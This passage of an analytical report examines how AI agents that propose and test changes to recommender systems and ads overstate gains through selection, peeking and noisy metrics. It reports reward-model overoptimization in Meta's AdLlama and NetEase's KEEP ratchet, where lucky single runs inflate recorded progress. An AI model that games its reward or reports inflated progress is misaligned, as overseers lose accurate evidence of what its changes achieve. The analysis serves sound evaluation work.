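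Human ratings are a cheaper check, and a few hundred may be enough to correct a panel of AI judges. In simulations with 20 judges that shared a bias, *Rich Insights from Cheap Signals* (2026) used 100 or 400 human labels to learn how the judges' scores relate to human opinion. The correction worked well unless the judges were near-copies of one another and also measured something different from what people valued. Zerhoudi used real survey answers from seven countries to correct simulated answers for five others, which cut the average error from 19 to 13 percentage points. This correction removes only the error common to all countries. Similarly, a firm that removed the error common to all its candidates would compare them more fairly with the current version, but the same candidate would win.

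If human raters can check only some candidates, a firm might send them the ones its AI judges disagree on most. In Zerhoudi's data, this helped only a little. Of the between-country comparisons that gave a clear verdict, 64% were off by more than ten percentage points. Setting aside the 20% on which the judges disagreed most lowered this share to 55%.

Hut and Masoero warn that screening may also filter out changes that benefit customers the model represents poorly, such as infrequent shoppers. Since these changes never reach an A/B test, the firm would not notice the loss. Filling some test slots at random gives such changes a chance of being tested. The firm still has to look at results for these customers separately, because a benefit to a small group barely moves the overall average.

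## AI agents that propose and test changes to recommender systems

A recommender system decides which videos, posts or products each user of an app sees, and in what order. In 2026 several large platforms reported that AI agents write and test changes to these systems. YouTube, the Chinese video app Kuaishou and the Chinese games company NetEase describe their process in enough detail to show at which stages they select changes. All three screen changes before trying some of them on users in A/B tests. This screening does not inflate the A/B results, so how much the winning change's result overstates its benefit depends on how many changes the firm chooses among using those results, and on whether it measures the winner again.

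### Two loops at YouTube

YouTube divides the work between two agents. The offline agent starts up every five minutes to propose changes, launch training runs and score the results. It can rewrite the training algorithm, the structure of the neural network, or the reward, the formula that defines success with users. It scores new algorithms and networks by their prediction error on stored data. A new reward changes what the model predicts, so the agent scores rewards by a proxy instead, such as how well the model's predictions correlate with long watches.

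The online agent ranks all candidates once a day, using their offline scores and any live results. It gives traffic to the top candidates and ends the live tests of those that dropped out of the top group. Engineers only supply the initial research idea and review the live results.

With this system, the number of experiments rose from between one and ten a week to on the order of 100. Wang and colleagues do not say how many of these experiments reached users, and the overstatement of live results depends on that number. They report the following gains, with 95% intervals. One metric covers all of YouTube, and the other covers only the part of the product that the change affects.

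| Change | All of YouTube | Affected part |
|---|---|---|
| New training algorithm | +0.06% [+0.03%, +0.09%] | +0.12% [+0.05%, +0.19%] |
| Training four times as fast | −0.01% [−0.05%, +0.03%] | +0.06% [−0.02%, +0.13%] |
| Training twice as fast again | +0.01% [−0.03%, +0.05%] | +0.09% [+0.04%, +0.15%] |
| Gated network | +0.06% [+0.02%, +0.11%] | +0.14% [+0.08%, +0.21%] |
| Refined gates | −0.02% [−0.05%, +0.01%] | +0.12% [+0.05%, +0.19%] |
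| New reward | +0.05% [+0.02%, +0.08%] | +0.17% [+0.13%, +0.22%] |
| Tuned reward | +0.05% [+0.01%, +0.08%] | +0.21% [+0.13%, +0.29%] |
| Second product area: new training algorithm | +0.03% [+0.01%, +0.05%] | +0.16% [+0.06%, +0.26%] |
| Second product area: new network | +0.08% [+0.04%, +0.13%] | +1.10% [+0.98%, +1.22%] |

The interval for the first gain of 0.06% implies a standard error of about 0.015%. If YouTube had tested 100 useless changes on users with the same precision, the best would have shown a gain of 0.038% on average, and the chance of any reaching 0.06% would have been below 1%. The 0.06% gain is therefore very probably real, but part of it may be noise. If the true effects of live-tested changes average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.03%, the reliability is about 80% and the expected true gain is 0.048%. If the standard deviation is 0.01%, the reliability is 30%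 and the expected true gain is only 0.018%.

The seven YouTube-wide results in the first product area differ by more than noise would explain, and they fit a spread in true effects of roughly 0.03%. This suggests the overstatement is modest. But these changes did well enough to be reported, so the spread among all tested changes may be smaller, which would make the overstatement larger.

The tuned reward deserves more caution. Engineers had tried for months without improving both metrics. The agent then adjusted four numbers in the reward over two weeks, using only live results. It therefore chose settings on the same metrics that were reported, with no independent screen. The best of 100 useless settings would have scored about 0.045% on the YouTube-wide metric, nearly the 0.05% that the agent achieved. The number of settings it tried is unknown and may be far lower than 100. In either case,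 the 0.21% gain in the affected part is too large to be noise.

Wang and colleagues also compare the agents' gains with all launches in the same product area over six months. On average, the agents' changes beat 64% of the engineers' launches on the YouTube-wide metric and 73% on the narrower one. If the agents' winners came from more live tests than the engineers' did, their measured gains are more overstated, and the comparison is somewhat too favorable to the agents.

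### Five rounds at Kuaishou

Kuaishou uses an agent to improve how it recommends shopping videos. *A/B Agent* (Jiang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how the agent retrieves lessons from past experiments and writes new strategies, such as scoring formulas and their settings. AI judges rate each strategy for correctness, evidence, completeness, feasibility and novelty, and give it an overall score. The feasible strategy with the highest overall score goes to an A/B test. The agent then compares the result with earlier ones and either adjusts the strategy or replaces it. Human experts can stop a strategy that endangers the system, but they do not modify strategies or judge their benefits.

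The researchers checked this kind of judging against live results. An outside model's overall scores correlated at 0.67 with A/B test outcomes, far above the 0.3 that made screening useful in the earlier example. However, the strategies in this check varied widely. Those that improved the main metric averaged 6.0 out of 10 and those that worsened it averaged 4.2, while the agent's own proposals averaged 8.1 in a separate evaluation. The correlation may be much weaker among proposals that all score so well.

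The live trial had five rounds, each comparing a strategy on 10% of traffic with a control group of the same size. "Sales" here means the total value of goods sold through the shopping videos.

| Round | Days | Change in sales | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +1.123% | −3.38% to +5.62% |
| 2 | 1 | +2.566% | +0.20% to +4.93% |
| 3 | 2 | +2.902% | +0.38% to +5.43% |
| 4 | 2 | +3.253% | +1.41% to +5.10% |
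| 5 | 2 | +4.829% | +2.38% to +7.27% |

Jiang and colleagues report a gain of 4.829%, from the fifth and last round. In an appendix they present it as the result of an online A/B test, but the figures there match those from the fifth round, and they describe no later test on new data. The reported gain is therefore the score of the best of five strategies.

The results do not show clearly that the fifth strategy was better than the others. All five results fit well with a single true effect, best estimated at 3.2% (assuming 95% intervals). The fifth score would then be 1.6 points too high, about what one would expect for the best of five equal options with this much noise. But five equally good strategies would each score higher than the one before only about 1% of the time, so the agent may well have made progress. The fifth strategy's true gain is plausibly between 3.2% and 4.8%. Testing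 it for another eight days would have given an unbiased estimate with about half the standard error.

Orders rose by only 1.05% in that round, with an interval from −0.43% to +2.54%, so most of the sales gain came from a higher average value per order. Users may have bought more expensive products, or a few very large orders may have fallen into the treatment group during the two days.

Kuaishou's experts reached a gain of 2.679% after ten adjustments over 14 days. The agent took eight days and reached a gain 2.15 points higher. The standard error of this difference is about 1.9 points if the errors are independent, so the trial shows that the agent was faster but not that its strategy was better.

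### The KEEP ratchet at NetEase

*AutoLR* (Zhang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) describes AI agents that do the routine work of improving two video and post feeds in DASHEN, NetEase's app for gaming communities. Specialist agents propose changes and criticize one another's proposals. A fixed program selects which directions get the next trials. Other agents write the code, and the system trains the changed model and evaluates it on stored data, using a score that combines predictions of clicks and watch time. Engineers choose which promising changes go to an A/B test, and a "launch review" then determines which go to all users.

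Over several months the system completed 1,586 evaluations, and nine launch reviews recorded positive online results. Time spent on content rose by 1.0–1.7% in eight of these reviews, and the share of users who consumed content rose by 0.3–2.1% in six. The records don't include confidence intervals or the number of changes that failed in A/B tests, so nobody can estimate how much these nine results overstate the true gains.

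Zhang and colleagues openly acknowledge a fault in how the offline search accepts changes, which they call the KEEP ratchet. The system keeps a working version of the recommender's code, called the trunk, and measures each change against it. If one run shows a gain above a fixed floor, and no protected metric falls too far, the system marks the change KEEP and adds it to the trunk.

1. A change scores 0.0012 above the trunk. It really lowers the score by 0.0003, and the other 0.0015 is luck.
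2. The measured gain is above the floor, so the system adds the change to the trunk without repeating the run.
3. An agent then proposes a real improvement of 0.0012. If the system compares it with the trunk's recorded score, it will look 0.0003 worse on average and probably fail. If the system runs the trunk again, the comparison is fair, but each later KEEP can add another lucky error to the recorded total.
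4. The false success also affects where the system searches. It estimates a direction's success rate as (successes + 1)/(attempts + 2). After two failures the estimate is 1/4, and a false success on the third attempt raises it to 2/5. The system becomes more likely to try similar changes.
5. Only a KEEP alters the trunk, and every KEEP requires a measured gain. The recorded progress therefore never falls, even if the model gets worse.

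Using a recorded score in the third step causes the same lock-in that Hu and Tang measured in their instruction searches. At NetEase, the mistake also enters the code that later changes build on.

The software could raise the floor when scores varied a lot between repeated runs, but this option was off during the period the researchers audited, and they had kept no suitable measurements of the noise. The published shares imply that about 70 changes entered the trunk, each based on a single run.

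In one feed, 4.7% of the changes scored more than 0.001 above the trunk, but this could happen even if none of them improved the true score. Suppose every change lowered the true score by 0.00055, and all differences between changes came from normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.0009. The spread of the scores and the share above 0.001 would both roughly match NetEase's data. This extreme case is unlikely, because some of the system's changes later did well with users, but the offline scores alone cannot rule it out.

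Zhang and colleagues say they cannot use their archive to separate real progress from accumulated luck or to count false promotions. The archive has too few repeated runs of the same version, does not record the floor that applied to many decisions, and lacks reliable links between offline changes and the versions that went into A/B tests. People still control the A/B tests and launches, so Zhang and colleagues see wasted trials and a misleading search, rather than bad launches, as the immediate risk. They recommend repeating a run before any change enters the trunk and leaving the trunk alone if the noise is unknown, but they have not tested either measure.

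### A noise check at Meta

Meta ran a similar search with a partial safeguard. *MLE Agents* (Li, Liang and Raj, 2026) describes agents that improve the model for suggesting searches when a user taps the search bar. In each round, the system trained about seven changed models and retrained the current one without changes. It accepted a change only if the changed model's prediction error was at least 0.0005 lower than the retrained model's. It accepted 325 of 1,097 changes.

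Retraining gives each round a new baseline, but a change only has to beat it by a small margin, which the researchers set at the average difference between past runs of this kind. If they averaged the sizes of the differences and the noise is normally distributed, a useless change passes about 21% of the time, not far below the observed acceptance rate of 30%. All changes in a round are also compared with the same retrained model, so an unlucky baseline run makes them all look better. Li and colleagues therefore describe the 325 acceptances as search decisions, and note that some changes in the final model had worsened the score.

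The reported gain does not depend on these decisions being right. Engineers reviewed the accumulated changes, and Meta ran a separate A/B test of the resulting model for more than a week. The number of searches users made rose by 0.23%, plus or minus 0.15 percentage points. Because the test was separate, the agents' search for better changes did not inflate this figure. The test also showed that results appeared more slowly on screen, which the agents' offline score did not measure.

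### Where the extra experiments go

The number of experiments has risen most in tests that don't involve users. Meta's 1,097 changes took 31 days and led to one reported A/B test, while NetEase's 1,586 evaluations led to nine reported launches. *AgentX* (2026) reports that another system, at Kuaishou, combined parts of published recommendation models in 214 ways. Only 22 of the combinations reached an A/B test, and two qualified for launch. The paper also reports a three-week trial in which the same system changed recommendation strategies directly, with each of three AI workers running about 12 experiments at once, compared with 1.5 for an engineer.

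The three workers produced 374 ideas, of which 106 passed review, 100 reached an A/B test and ten qualified for launch. Live testing capacity was the main limit, since 65% of the rejections were due to conflicts such as another experiment already using the same setting. Qualifying required a statistically significant gain of a minimum size. At the usual 5% level, about 2.5 of 100 useless changes would show a significant gain, so perhaps two of the ten winners were false positives if most of the 100 changes did nothing. The minimum size requirement would lower this number. The engineers' ideas qualified about twice as often (5.1% against 2.7%), which suggests that a smaller share of their winners were false positives.

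A high share of successful offline experiments can also be weak evidence of improvement. *Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (Yang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 560 of 636 experiments (88%) on a related Kuaishou system beat the existing model in predicting user behavior. Each experiment can include several rounds of revision, and its result is the score of its best round. A useless change has a 50% chance of scoring above the existing model in one round, but an 88% chance of doing so at least once in three independent rounds.

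### Whether the winner gets a fresh test

All but one of these systems choose changes offline, then test them live before launch. Most then use the live results to choose again and report the winning score as the gain.

| System | Basis of the choice | Fresh user test of the final choice | Measured again after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Proxy metrics, then live results | None reported | None reported |
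| A/B Agent | AI judges, then live results | None reported | None reported |
| AutoLR | Offline score and engineers, then live results | None reported | None reported |
| AgentX | Review of ideas, then live results | None reported | None reported |
| MLE Agents | Offline score and engineers | Yes | None reported |
| RecSys Factory | Simulation on one day's data | None reported | Yes, direction only |

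*RecSys Factory* (Ao, Fang and Xu, 2026) describes the exception, a use of Tencent's platform in which staff adjust the weights that determine which offers customers see after paying a phone bill. The AI agent uses 8.44 million requests from a single day to calculate what would have happened with other weights, and searches for the weights that would have brought in the most revenue. It predicted revenue gains of 18% to 47% for the best four offers. Staff adopted three of the changes without an A/B test.

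Over the next 14 days, revenue moved in the predicted direction, but Ao and colleagues do not report by how much. Comparing the predicted and actual changes would have shown how far the search had overstated the gains. The team varied the settings by up to 20% in 20 trials, and the predicted gains stayed positive each time, but these trials used the same simulation, so they could not reveal its errors.

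Another Tencent case shows that selecting bad results has a similar effect. After an A/B test of a new recommendation model, the agent identified nine customer groups where the model seemed to do worse than the old rules. Staff switched these groups back, with an expected revenue gain of 14% to 45%. If they picked the groups because their results were poor, bad luck probably contributed to those results, and the expected gain is too high. A new test in the nine groups would have shown how much of that gain was real.

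In some systems, the agent's changes reach users without a separate launch decision. *CORAL* (2026) describes an agent that repeatedly changes how a live recommender divides resources among its components and learns from the measured effects. People supervise the process, but each change is already in use when its result arrives, so a lucky result can influence the next change before anyone has repeated the measurement. To measure the agent's overall effect, a firm could keep a random group of users on the original settings throughout and compare them with the other users over a period chosen in advance.

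## Choosing among AI-generated advertisements by click-through

Firms that advertise with a platform's AI tools usually leave most of the testing, and often much of the writing, to the platform.

1. A model generates variants. In Meta's Text Generation tool, which Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) describe in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, the advertiser enters a text, a language model suggests rewrites, and the advertiser chooses up to five versions to run.
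2. Other models predict how likely each user is to click or buy. Each time a user is about to see an ad, an auction combines these predictions with the advertisers' bids.
3. The platform shows more of the variants that do well early.
4. The advertiser sees each variant's results, and the variant with the highest click rate looks like the winner.

*Explaining Advantage+* (Rijo, 2026) describes how far Meta had automated these steps by September 2026. The advertiser supplies a goal, a budget, a country and some text or images, and Meta's Advantage+ system decides who sees which version of the ad, where and at what price. The shopping version of Advantage+ could already test up to 150 combinations of such material at its launch in 2022. Google's Performance Max (launched in 2021) and TikTok's Smart+ (2024) automate campaigns in a similar way.

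Meta released an image generator, Muse Image, in July 2026. *Brainlabs warns Meta's AI creative could leave brands unsure what worked* (Rijo, 2026) summarizes a column by an agency executive. The executive says Muse Image had not reached Advantage+ by November 9 and recommends testing such tools on a small part of a campaign. If Meta keeps changing an ad while it runs, the advertiser may see better results without learning which change caused them.

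### The best of 1,000 identical advertisements

Suppose a platform shows 1,000 ads 10,000 times each, and every ad has a true click rate of 1%. An ad gets 100 clicks on average, with a standard deviation of about 10. The formula for the best of N candidates gives about 132 clicks for the luckiest ad. Its measured click rate of 1.32% makes it look about a third better than average, although all the ads are equally good.

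For N identical ads with a true click rate of p and n views each, the winner's apparent lift is about

k(N) · √((1 − p) / (p · n)).

Bringing this below 5% for 1,000 ads takes about 416,000 views per ad, or 42 times as many as before. At $5 per thousand views, the whole test would cost about $2 million instead of $50,000. With only five ads, 54,000 views each would be enough.

Ads differ in their true click rates, so part of the winner's lead is usually real. Suppose the true rates of 1,000 ads average 1%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and each ad gets 10,000 views. The ad with the most clicks will have an observed rate of about 1.46% and a true rate that averages 1.23%, so about half of its apparent lift is real.

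### Showing more of the early leaders

A bandit algorithm shifts views towards the ads that have done well so far, while still trying others, instead of giving every ad an equal share.

In a simple two-stage version, the platform first shows each of the 1,000 ads 2,000 times, then drops all but the top 20 and shows each of those another 400,000 times. The total is 10 million views, the same as before.

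| Winner's click rate | Equal shares | Two stages |
|---|---|---|
| Identical ads, measured | 1.32% | 1.03% |
| Identical ads, true | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| Varied ads, measured | 1.46% | 1.28% |
| Varied ads, true | 1.23% | 1.27% |

With two stages, the firm gets a slightly better ad and a much more accurate estimate of its click rate. The best ad has only about a one in four chance of passing the first stage, but the firm loses little when it is dropped because several others are nearly as good.

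However, the averages for the rejected ads are now too low. Suppose two ads both have a true click rate of 1%, and the platform shows each of them 10,000 times. On average, the leader's observed rate will be 1.056% and the other ad's will be 0.944%. If the leader gets the next 80,000 views, its average will fall to 1.006%, while the other ad's stays at 0.944%. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* explains that lucky averages return towards the truth as more data arrive, but unlucky ones stay low because the algorithm stops collecting data on them.

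Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, prove that the bias can be positive or negative. Giving more views to the leading ads lowers the expected average of any ad that the firm names in advance, to 0.975% in the two-ad example. Reporting whichever ad leads at the end raises the expected average, and so does stopping as soon as an ad looks good.

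The bias matters most when a firm compares the winner with its old ad. In the example, the winner appears to be 7% better than the loser, although its own click rate is only 0.6% too high. If the loser was the human-written original, the firm will credit the AI tool with a lift that doesn't exist. It can avoid this by giving the original and the winner equal numbers of new views after the search ends.

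### Different people see each advertisement

A platform's comparison of ads is not a clean experiment, however many views each ad gets. Random assignment determines only which ad a user is eligible to see, unlike in an ordinary A/B test. The targeting algorithm then selects which eligible users see the ad, and it selects different kinds of people for different ads. Braun and Schwartz (2024) analyse this "divergent delivery" in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*.

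A 2018 test of job ads on Facebook for the City of Detroit reached different mixes of users with different ads, even though all the ads had the same intended audience. Women made up 52.2% of the users who saw the ads for domestic violence officers and 47.4% of those who saw the ads for patrol officers. The city wanted to know which messages would attract applicants, so that it could also use them on posters and at job fairs. Correcting for gender would not have solved the problem, because Facebook's algorithm also uses detailed information about users that advertisers never see.

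Divergent delivery can reverse a result. Suppose a landscaper tests an ad about beauty against one about saving water. Gardening enthusiasts click on the beauty ad 3% of the time and on the water ad 2.5% of the time. For everyone else, the rates are 1% and 0.8%, so both groups prefer the beauty ad. If enthusiasts make up 30% of the people who see the beauty ad and 80% of those who see the water ad, the overall click rates are 1.6% and 2.16%, and the water ad appears 35% better.

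In *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025) compared the audiences of competing ads in 181,890 A/B tests on Meta's platforms, using 86 user characteristics. The audiences differed significantly in 25% of the comparisons, whereas chance alone would produce about 5%.

The researchers, four of whom work for Meta at least part-time, consider this a useful feature. An advertiser that will run the winner on the same platform wants to know how the ad and its targeting perform together, and the test measures that. This is a good reason to use the test to choose an ad, but it doesn't justify concluding that people prefer messages about saving water. If the landscaper tells an AI model to write the next hundred ads about water, that decision may be based on a difference between audiences.

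Advertisers can reduce the problem by having the platform show each ad to as many people as possible, rather than to the people most likely to respond. The ads also need the same budget, target audience and placement, and each user should see an ad about once. Burtch and colleagues found no clear imbalance in 20 tests with such settings. *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026), an experiment on how comments below a post affect readers, also optimized for reach for this reason. But the ad that wins with a broad audience may not be the best one for the people the platform later targets.

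### Meta's model trained on clicks

Meta has also used click data to train the model that writes the ads. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues trained a reward model on about 7 million pairs of human-written texts to predict which text in a pair had the higher click rate. Both texts in a pair came from the same ad, with the same image and target audience, and each had at least 2,000 views. The researchers then trained a language model, AdLlama, to write texts that the reward model scored highly.

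The reward model picked the right text in only 57% of new pairs, partly because the data are noisy. With 2,000 views per text and a click rate of 3%, a text whose true click rate is 10% higher gets more clicks only about 70% of the time. Divergent delivery may add further error, since the two texts in a pair could have reached different people.

The reward model's scores kept rising during training, but the texts eventually became repetitive or irrelevant. This is the overoptimization that Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured in experiments with learned rewards. The Meta team used a small number of human ratings and a second reward model, trained on other data, to choose a version of AdLlama from before the texts got worse.

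In a ten-week live test in early 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 US advertisers either AdLlama or an earlier model that imitated a set of curated ads. The advertisers created about 640,000 ad variations. The click rate was about 3.3% for advertisers with AdLlama and 3.1% for those with the earlier model, a relative gain of 6.7% with a 95% interval from roughly 1% to 13%.

This gain covers all the ads that each advertiser created during the test to get a direct response, such as a click or a purchase, not just the best-scoring ad, whose score could be partly luck. It is based on the ads' views and clicks in Facebook's mobile feed. Better writing may not explain all of the gain, because advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations, which gave the platform more to choose from.

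The control group used an AI model too, so the test cannot show whether AdLlama writes better ads than people do. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues do not report purchases, returns or complaints. They used the click rate as a proxy for the purchase rate because purchases were too rare to give a clear signal. The study is good evidence that training on clicks increases clicks, but it does not show whether advertisers sold more.

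### AI-made against human-made advertisements

Comparisons with human-made ads give mixed results, even for clicks. NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox* summarizes experiments in which ads made entirely by AI got up to 19% more clicks than ads by human experts. If 19% was the highest of several estimates, it is probably too high, because picking the highest estimate favors those inflated by chance. Using AI to modify the experts' ads brought no significant gain, and telling people that AI had made an ad reduced clicks by 31.5%.

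*AI in disguise* (Exner, Hartmann and colleagues, 2025) studied ads on Taboola, a company that places ads on news sites. Ads with AI-made images had a click rate of 0.76%, compared with 0.65% for ads with human-made images. The researchers then compared only ads that the same advertiser had created on the same day for the same campaign. Among these 4,633 ads, those with AI-made images had a click rate about 4% lower after adjusting for other features of the ads, with a 95% interval from −13% to +6%. The raw lead of 17% therefore probably came from differences in which campaigns used AI images and when.

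AI images that raters thought were human-made got more clicks than comparable human-made images. This suggests that a firm could gain by picking the more natural-looking AI images, although those may also be better in other ways.

Sales figures are rarer. Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, analysed experiments at a large international online retailer, including two on advertising. In one, the retailer advertised 1.24 million products on Google, each randomly assigned either its seller's original title or an AI-written one. Sales were 4.5% lower with the AI titles (interval −12% to +3%). The AI titles also got fewer views and clicks, perhaps because the model left out words that shoppers search for.

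In the other experiment, the retailer sent messages to the phones of 13.7 million customers. The control group received about 2,000 human-written messages. About 40% of customers in the treatment group received AI-written messages, in 2.7 million versions. The share of customers who bought something was 3% higher in the treatment group. Sales were 1.6% higher, but the interval runs from −5% to +8%, so even with 13.7 million customers the experiment could not show whether the AI-written messages increased sales.

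### Misleading claims

Choosing by clicks can favor exaggeration, as in the earlier example of the shop that picks headlines. In slides about the Taboola study, Netzer, Hartmann and colleagues show two ads headed "Unsold Gazebos Are Selling Almost For Nothing!" with click rates of 1.3% and 1.4%. Two ads for a list of the best laptops for programming had rates of about 0.5%. The researchers chose these ads as illustrations, and the products differ, so the comparison doesn't show that the sensational wording caused the extra clicks. But a system trained only on such data could learn to imitate the gazebo headline.

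Fang and colleagues looked for signs that AI-written content misleads customers. Among customers who bought something, the share of orders returned within a year was 11.4% lower in the group that included the AI messages, and product ratings did not change significantly. This is evidence against the idea that AI writing is misleading in itself. However, they do not say that the retailer chose the messages by click rate. A firm that generates thousands of messages and keeps the most clicked ones may get a worse result.

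### Whether optimizing for purchases is enough

Platforms can respond to these concerns by pointing out that advertisers can optimize for purchases instead of clicks. Suppose a misleading ad gets clicks from 2% of viewers, of whom 1% buy, while an honest one gets clicks from 1.2%, of whom 2.5% buy. Per 100,000 views, the misleading ad brings in 20 purchases and the honest one 30. A system that counts purchases will pick the honest ad if it has enough data. When Meta launched its automated shopping campaigns, it reported that they cut the cost per purchase by 12% in 15 A/B tests against advertisers' usual campaigns, according to Rijo's account of Advantage+.

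The main difficulty is noise. After 10,000 views each, the honest ad averages three purchases and the misleading ad averages two, so the honest ad will be ahead only about 60% of the time. For it to be ahead 95% of the time, each ad needs about 135,000 views.

A firm that switches from clicks to purchases reduces metric error but increases noise. With many candidates, this noise makes the winner's score nearly useless. If 2% of the people who click make a purchase, each of the 1,000 identical ads in the earlier example averages two purchases per 10,000 views, but the luckiest one will have about eight and will seem to sell four times as well as the average ad. Bringing this overstatement below 5% would take about 21 million views per ad, 50 times as many as for clicks.

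Ordinary tests are far smaller than that. Among the Meta tests in which both ads had the same settings, those that optimized for purchases or similar actions averaged about 23,000 views. At the rates in this example, that would yield about five purchases across both ads. The amount customers spend varies even more than the number of purchases. In the retailer's message experiment, estimating sales as precisely as clicks, in percentage terms, would have taken roughly 60 times as many customers.

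A platform should be able to choose ads better than a single advertiser can, because it can learn from millions of campaigns which kinds of ads lead to purchases. But this doesn't make the purchase count in one advertiser's report less noisy. Platforms also no longer observe all purchases directly. Since Apple restricted tracking on iPhones in 2021, Meta has had to estimate part of the link between ads and purchases.

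Optimizing for purchases also makes the audiences differ more. In the tests with matched settings, 32% of comparisons between audiences were significant when the goal was a purchase or similar action, compared with 18% when the goal was product awareness.

Meta's A/B tests count purchases that the system attributes to an ad, including ones people would have made anyway. Suppose a shop's first ad reaches loyal customers and gets credit for 100 purchases, 80 of which would have happened without it. A second ad reaches new customers and gets credit for 60 purchases, 10 of which would have happened without it. The first ad wins the test, even though it caused only 20 purchases and the second caused 50. If Meta's 15 tests counted purchases this way, the 12% saving does not show that the automated campaigns produced more additional sales for the same money.

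Meta offers another kind of experiment, the Lift test, which measures additional purchases. Meta randomly withholds a campaign from some users and counts all purchases in both groups, whether or not the buyer saw an ad. Burtch and colleagues checked 3,204 of these tests and found that the groups were as similar as random assignment should make them. Braun and Schwartz point out that comparing the lifts of two ads still mixes the effect of the content with that of the audience. But a firm that has already chosen an ad can use a Lift test to find out how many purchases its campaign adds.

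Even a Lift test leaves some of the metric error. If it counts purchases over a few weeks, it will include orders that customers later return and miss customers who stop buying because the ad misled them. The Taboola researchers tested whether people who clicked on ads with AI-made images were less likely to complete a purchase. They estimated that purchases per click were about 18% higher than for human-made images, with an interval from roughly −5% to +46%, which makes a large drop unlikely. ExchangeWire presented the findings as proof that advertisers need not give up conversions to produce ads faster, but the researchers had no data on returns or on whether customers came back.

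## Early stopping, repeated analysis and many metrics in A/B tests

A firm can get a false winner even when it tests a single change. It can look at the result on different metrics, for different groups of users, over different dates, or at different points during the test. Each look is another chance to mistake noise for a gain.

Suppose a change does nothing, and a team checks it on 20 independent metrics at the 5% significance level. The chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Half of these false results are losses, so the chance of at least one significant gain is 1 − 0.975^20, or 40%. Real metrics are correlated, since users who click more also tend to buy more, which lowers both figures. But if the team also splits the results by five countries, it makes 100 comparisons, and the chance of a false gain could be as high as 92%.

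Leaving out data after the test has a similar effect. A useless change tested for 14 days with equal traffic has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant gain. If the team drops the worst day and analyses the other 13 as if it had planned to, the chance rises to about 6%. Dropping the two worst days raises it to about 12%.

Researchers call it p-hacking when a team changes the analysis or the length of a test until the p-value falls below the threshold. Teams can do this unintentionally. For example, a team may exclude a day with bad results because of a server problem, without checking for similar problems on days with good results.

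### Stopping when the result looks good

Peeking means checking a running test repeatedly and stopping as soon as the result is significant. *Profit over Proxies* (2025) warns that ten checks can raise a false-positive rate of 5% to over 20%. If the checks are evenly spaced, the rate is about 19%, and roughly half of these false positives appear as gains. This is lower than the 40% expected from ten independent tests because each check reuses the data from earlier ones. If the test can run indefinitely, the false-positive rate approaches 100%, because random variation eventually pushes the result past any fixed significance threshold.

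Extending a test that fell just short of significance is a mild form of peeking. If a firm doubles the length of every test that is not significant at the planned end, its false-positive rate rises from 5% to about 8%.

Peeking also inflates the measured gain. In the earlier example of a shop where 5% of users buy something, a test with 100,000 users per group has a standard error of 0.1 percentage points. After only 10,000 users per group, the standard error is 0.31 points, so a gain has to reach 0.6 points, a lift of 12%, to be significant. If the true lift is 4% and the shop stops at this check because the gain is significant, it will record at least three times the real gain.

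A team can also keep changing a feature and testing it again until it wins, which *Continuous Monitoring of A/B Tests without Pain* (2016) lists among common bad practices. If a team tests ten versions that have no effect, there is a 22% chance that at least one will show a significant gain, even if the team runs each test correctly.

### How many winners are false

The share of winners that are false can be much higher than the false-positive rate. Suppose a firm tests 1,000 candidates, of which 50 help and 950 do nothing. If its tests have a power of 80%, meaning that they detect 80% of the changes that help, the firm will find about 40 real winners. With a false-positive rate of 2.5%, it will also get 950 · 0.025, or about 24, false ones, so about 37% of its 64 winners are false. This share, averaged over many such programs, is the false discovery rate.

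In general, if a share h of candidates helps and the rest do nothing, the share of false winners is about

0.025 · (1 − h) / (0.025 · (1 − h) + power · h).

*A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) applies this formula to companies' published success rates. These rates are rough because nobody knows how many of the successes were real. The last two rows of the table extend the calculation to lower rates.

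| Share of candidates that help | Source of the rate | False winners at 80% power | False winners at 20% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | Microsoft | 6% | 20% |
| 15% | Bing | 15% | 41% |
| 10% | Booking.com, Google Ads, Netflix | 22% | 53% |
| 8% | Airbnb search | 26% | 59% |
| 5% | Example above | 37% | 70% |
| 1% | Hypothetical | 76% | 93% |

A firm that tests AI-generated candidates can move down this table if good ideas are rarer among them, and to the right-hand column if it splits the same traffic among more tests. Peeking increases the number of false winners. In the example, checking each test ten times would produce about 95 in total, so about two thirds of the firm's winners would be false even if it found all 50 helpful changes.

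Kohavi and colleagues discuss a published test in which 12 of 75 visitors responded to a new page, compared with 3 of 82 for the old one. The lift was 337%, with a p-value of 0.009. The researchers had worked on tens of thousands of tests and had never seen a lift near that size. Detecting a lift of 10%, which is large for a single change, would have taken about 42,000 visitors per group. The test had about 80 per group, which gave it about 3% power to detect such a lift. Even at Microsoft's success rate of 33%, a significant gain from such a test would be false 63% of the time.

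A firm can reduce the number of false winners by lowering the significance threshold or by repeating tests. With a threshold of 0.5% instead of 5%, the 1,000 candidates would yield about 25 real winners and 2 false ones. If the firm kept the 5% threshold but tested all 64 winners again on new users, about 32 real winners and fewer than one false winner would pass both tests. This adds only 6% to the number of tests, because the firm retests only the candidates that have already done well. Kohavi mentions in a comment on the paper that Airbnb's search team used a threshold of 1% and reran tests with p-values between 1% and 10%.

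### What happened on commercial platforms

Optimizely sells A/B testing software. In 2014 its dashboard showed customers each version's "chance to beat the baseline", which was really one minus the p-value, and customers could end a test at any time. Berman, Pekelis and colleagues (2018), in *p-Hacking in A/B Testing*, studied 2,101 of these tests using daily records. They compared tests just below and just above a confidence threshold. These tests should otherwise be alike, so if the share being ended jumps at the threshold, that suggests people are reacting to it.

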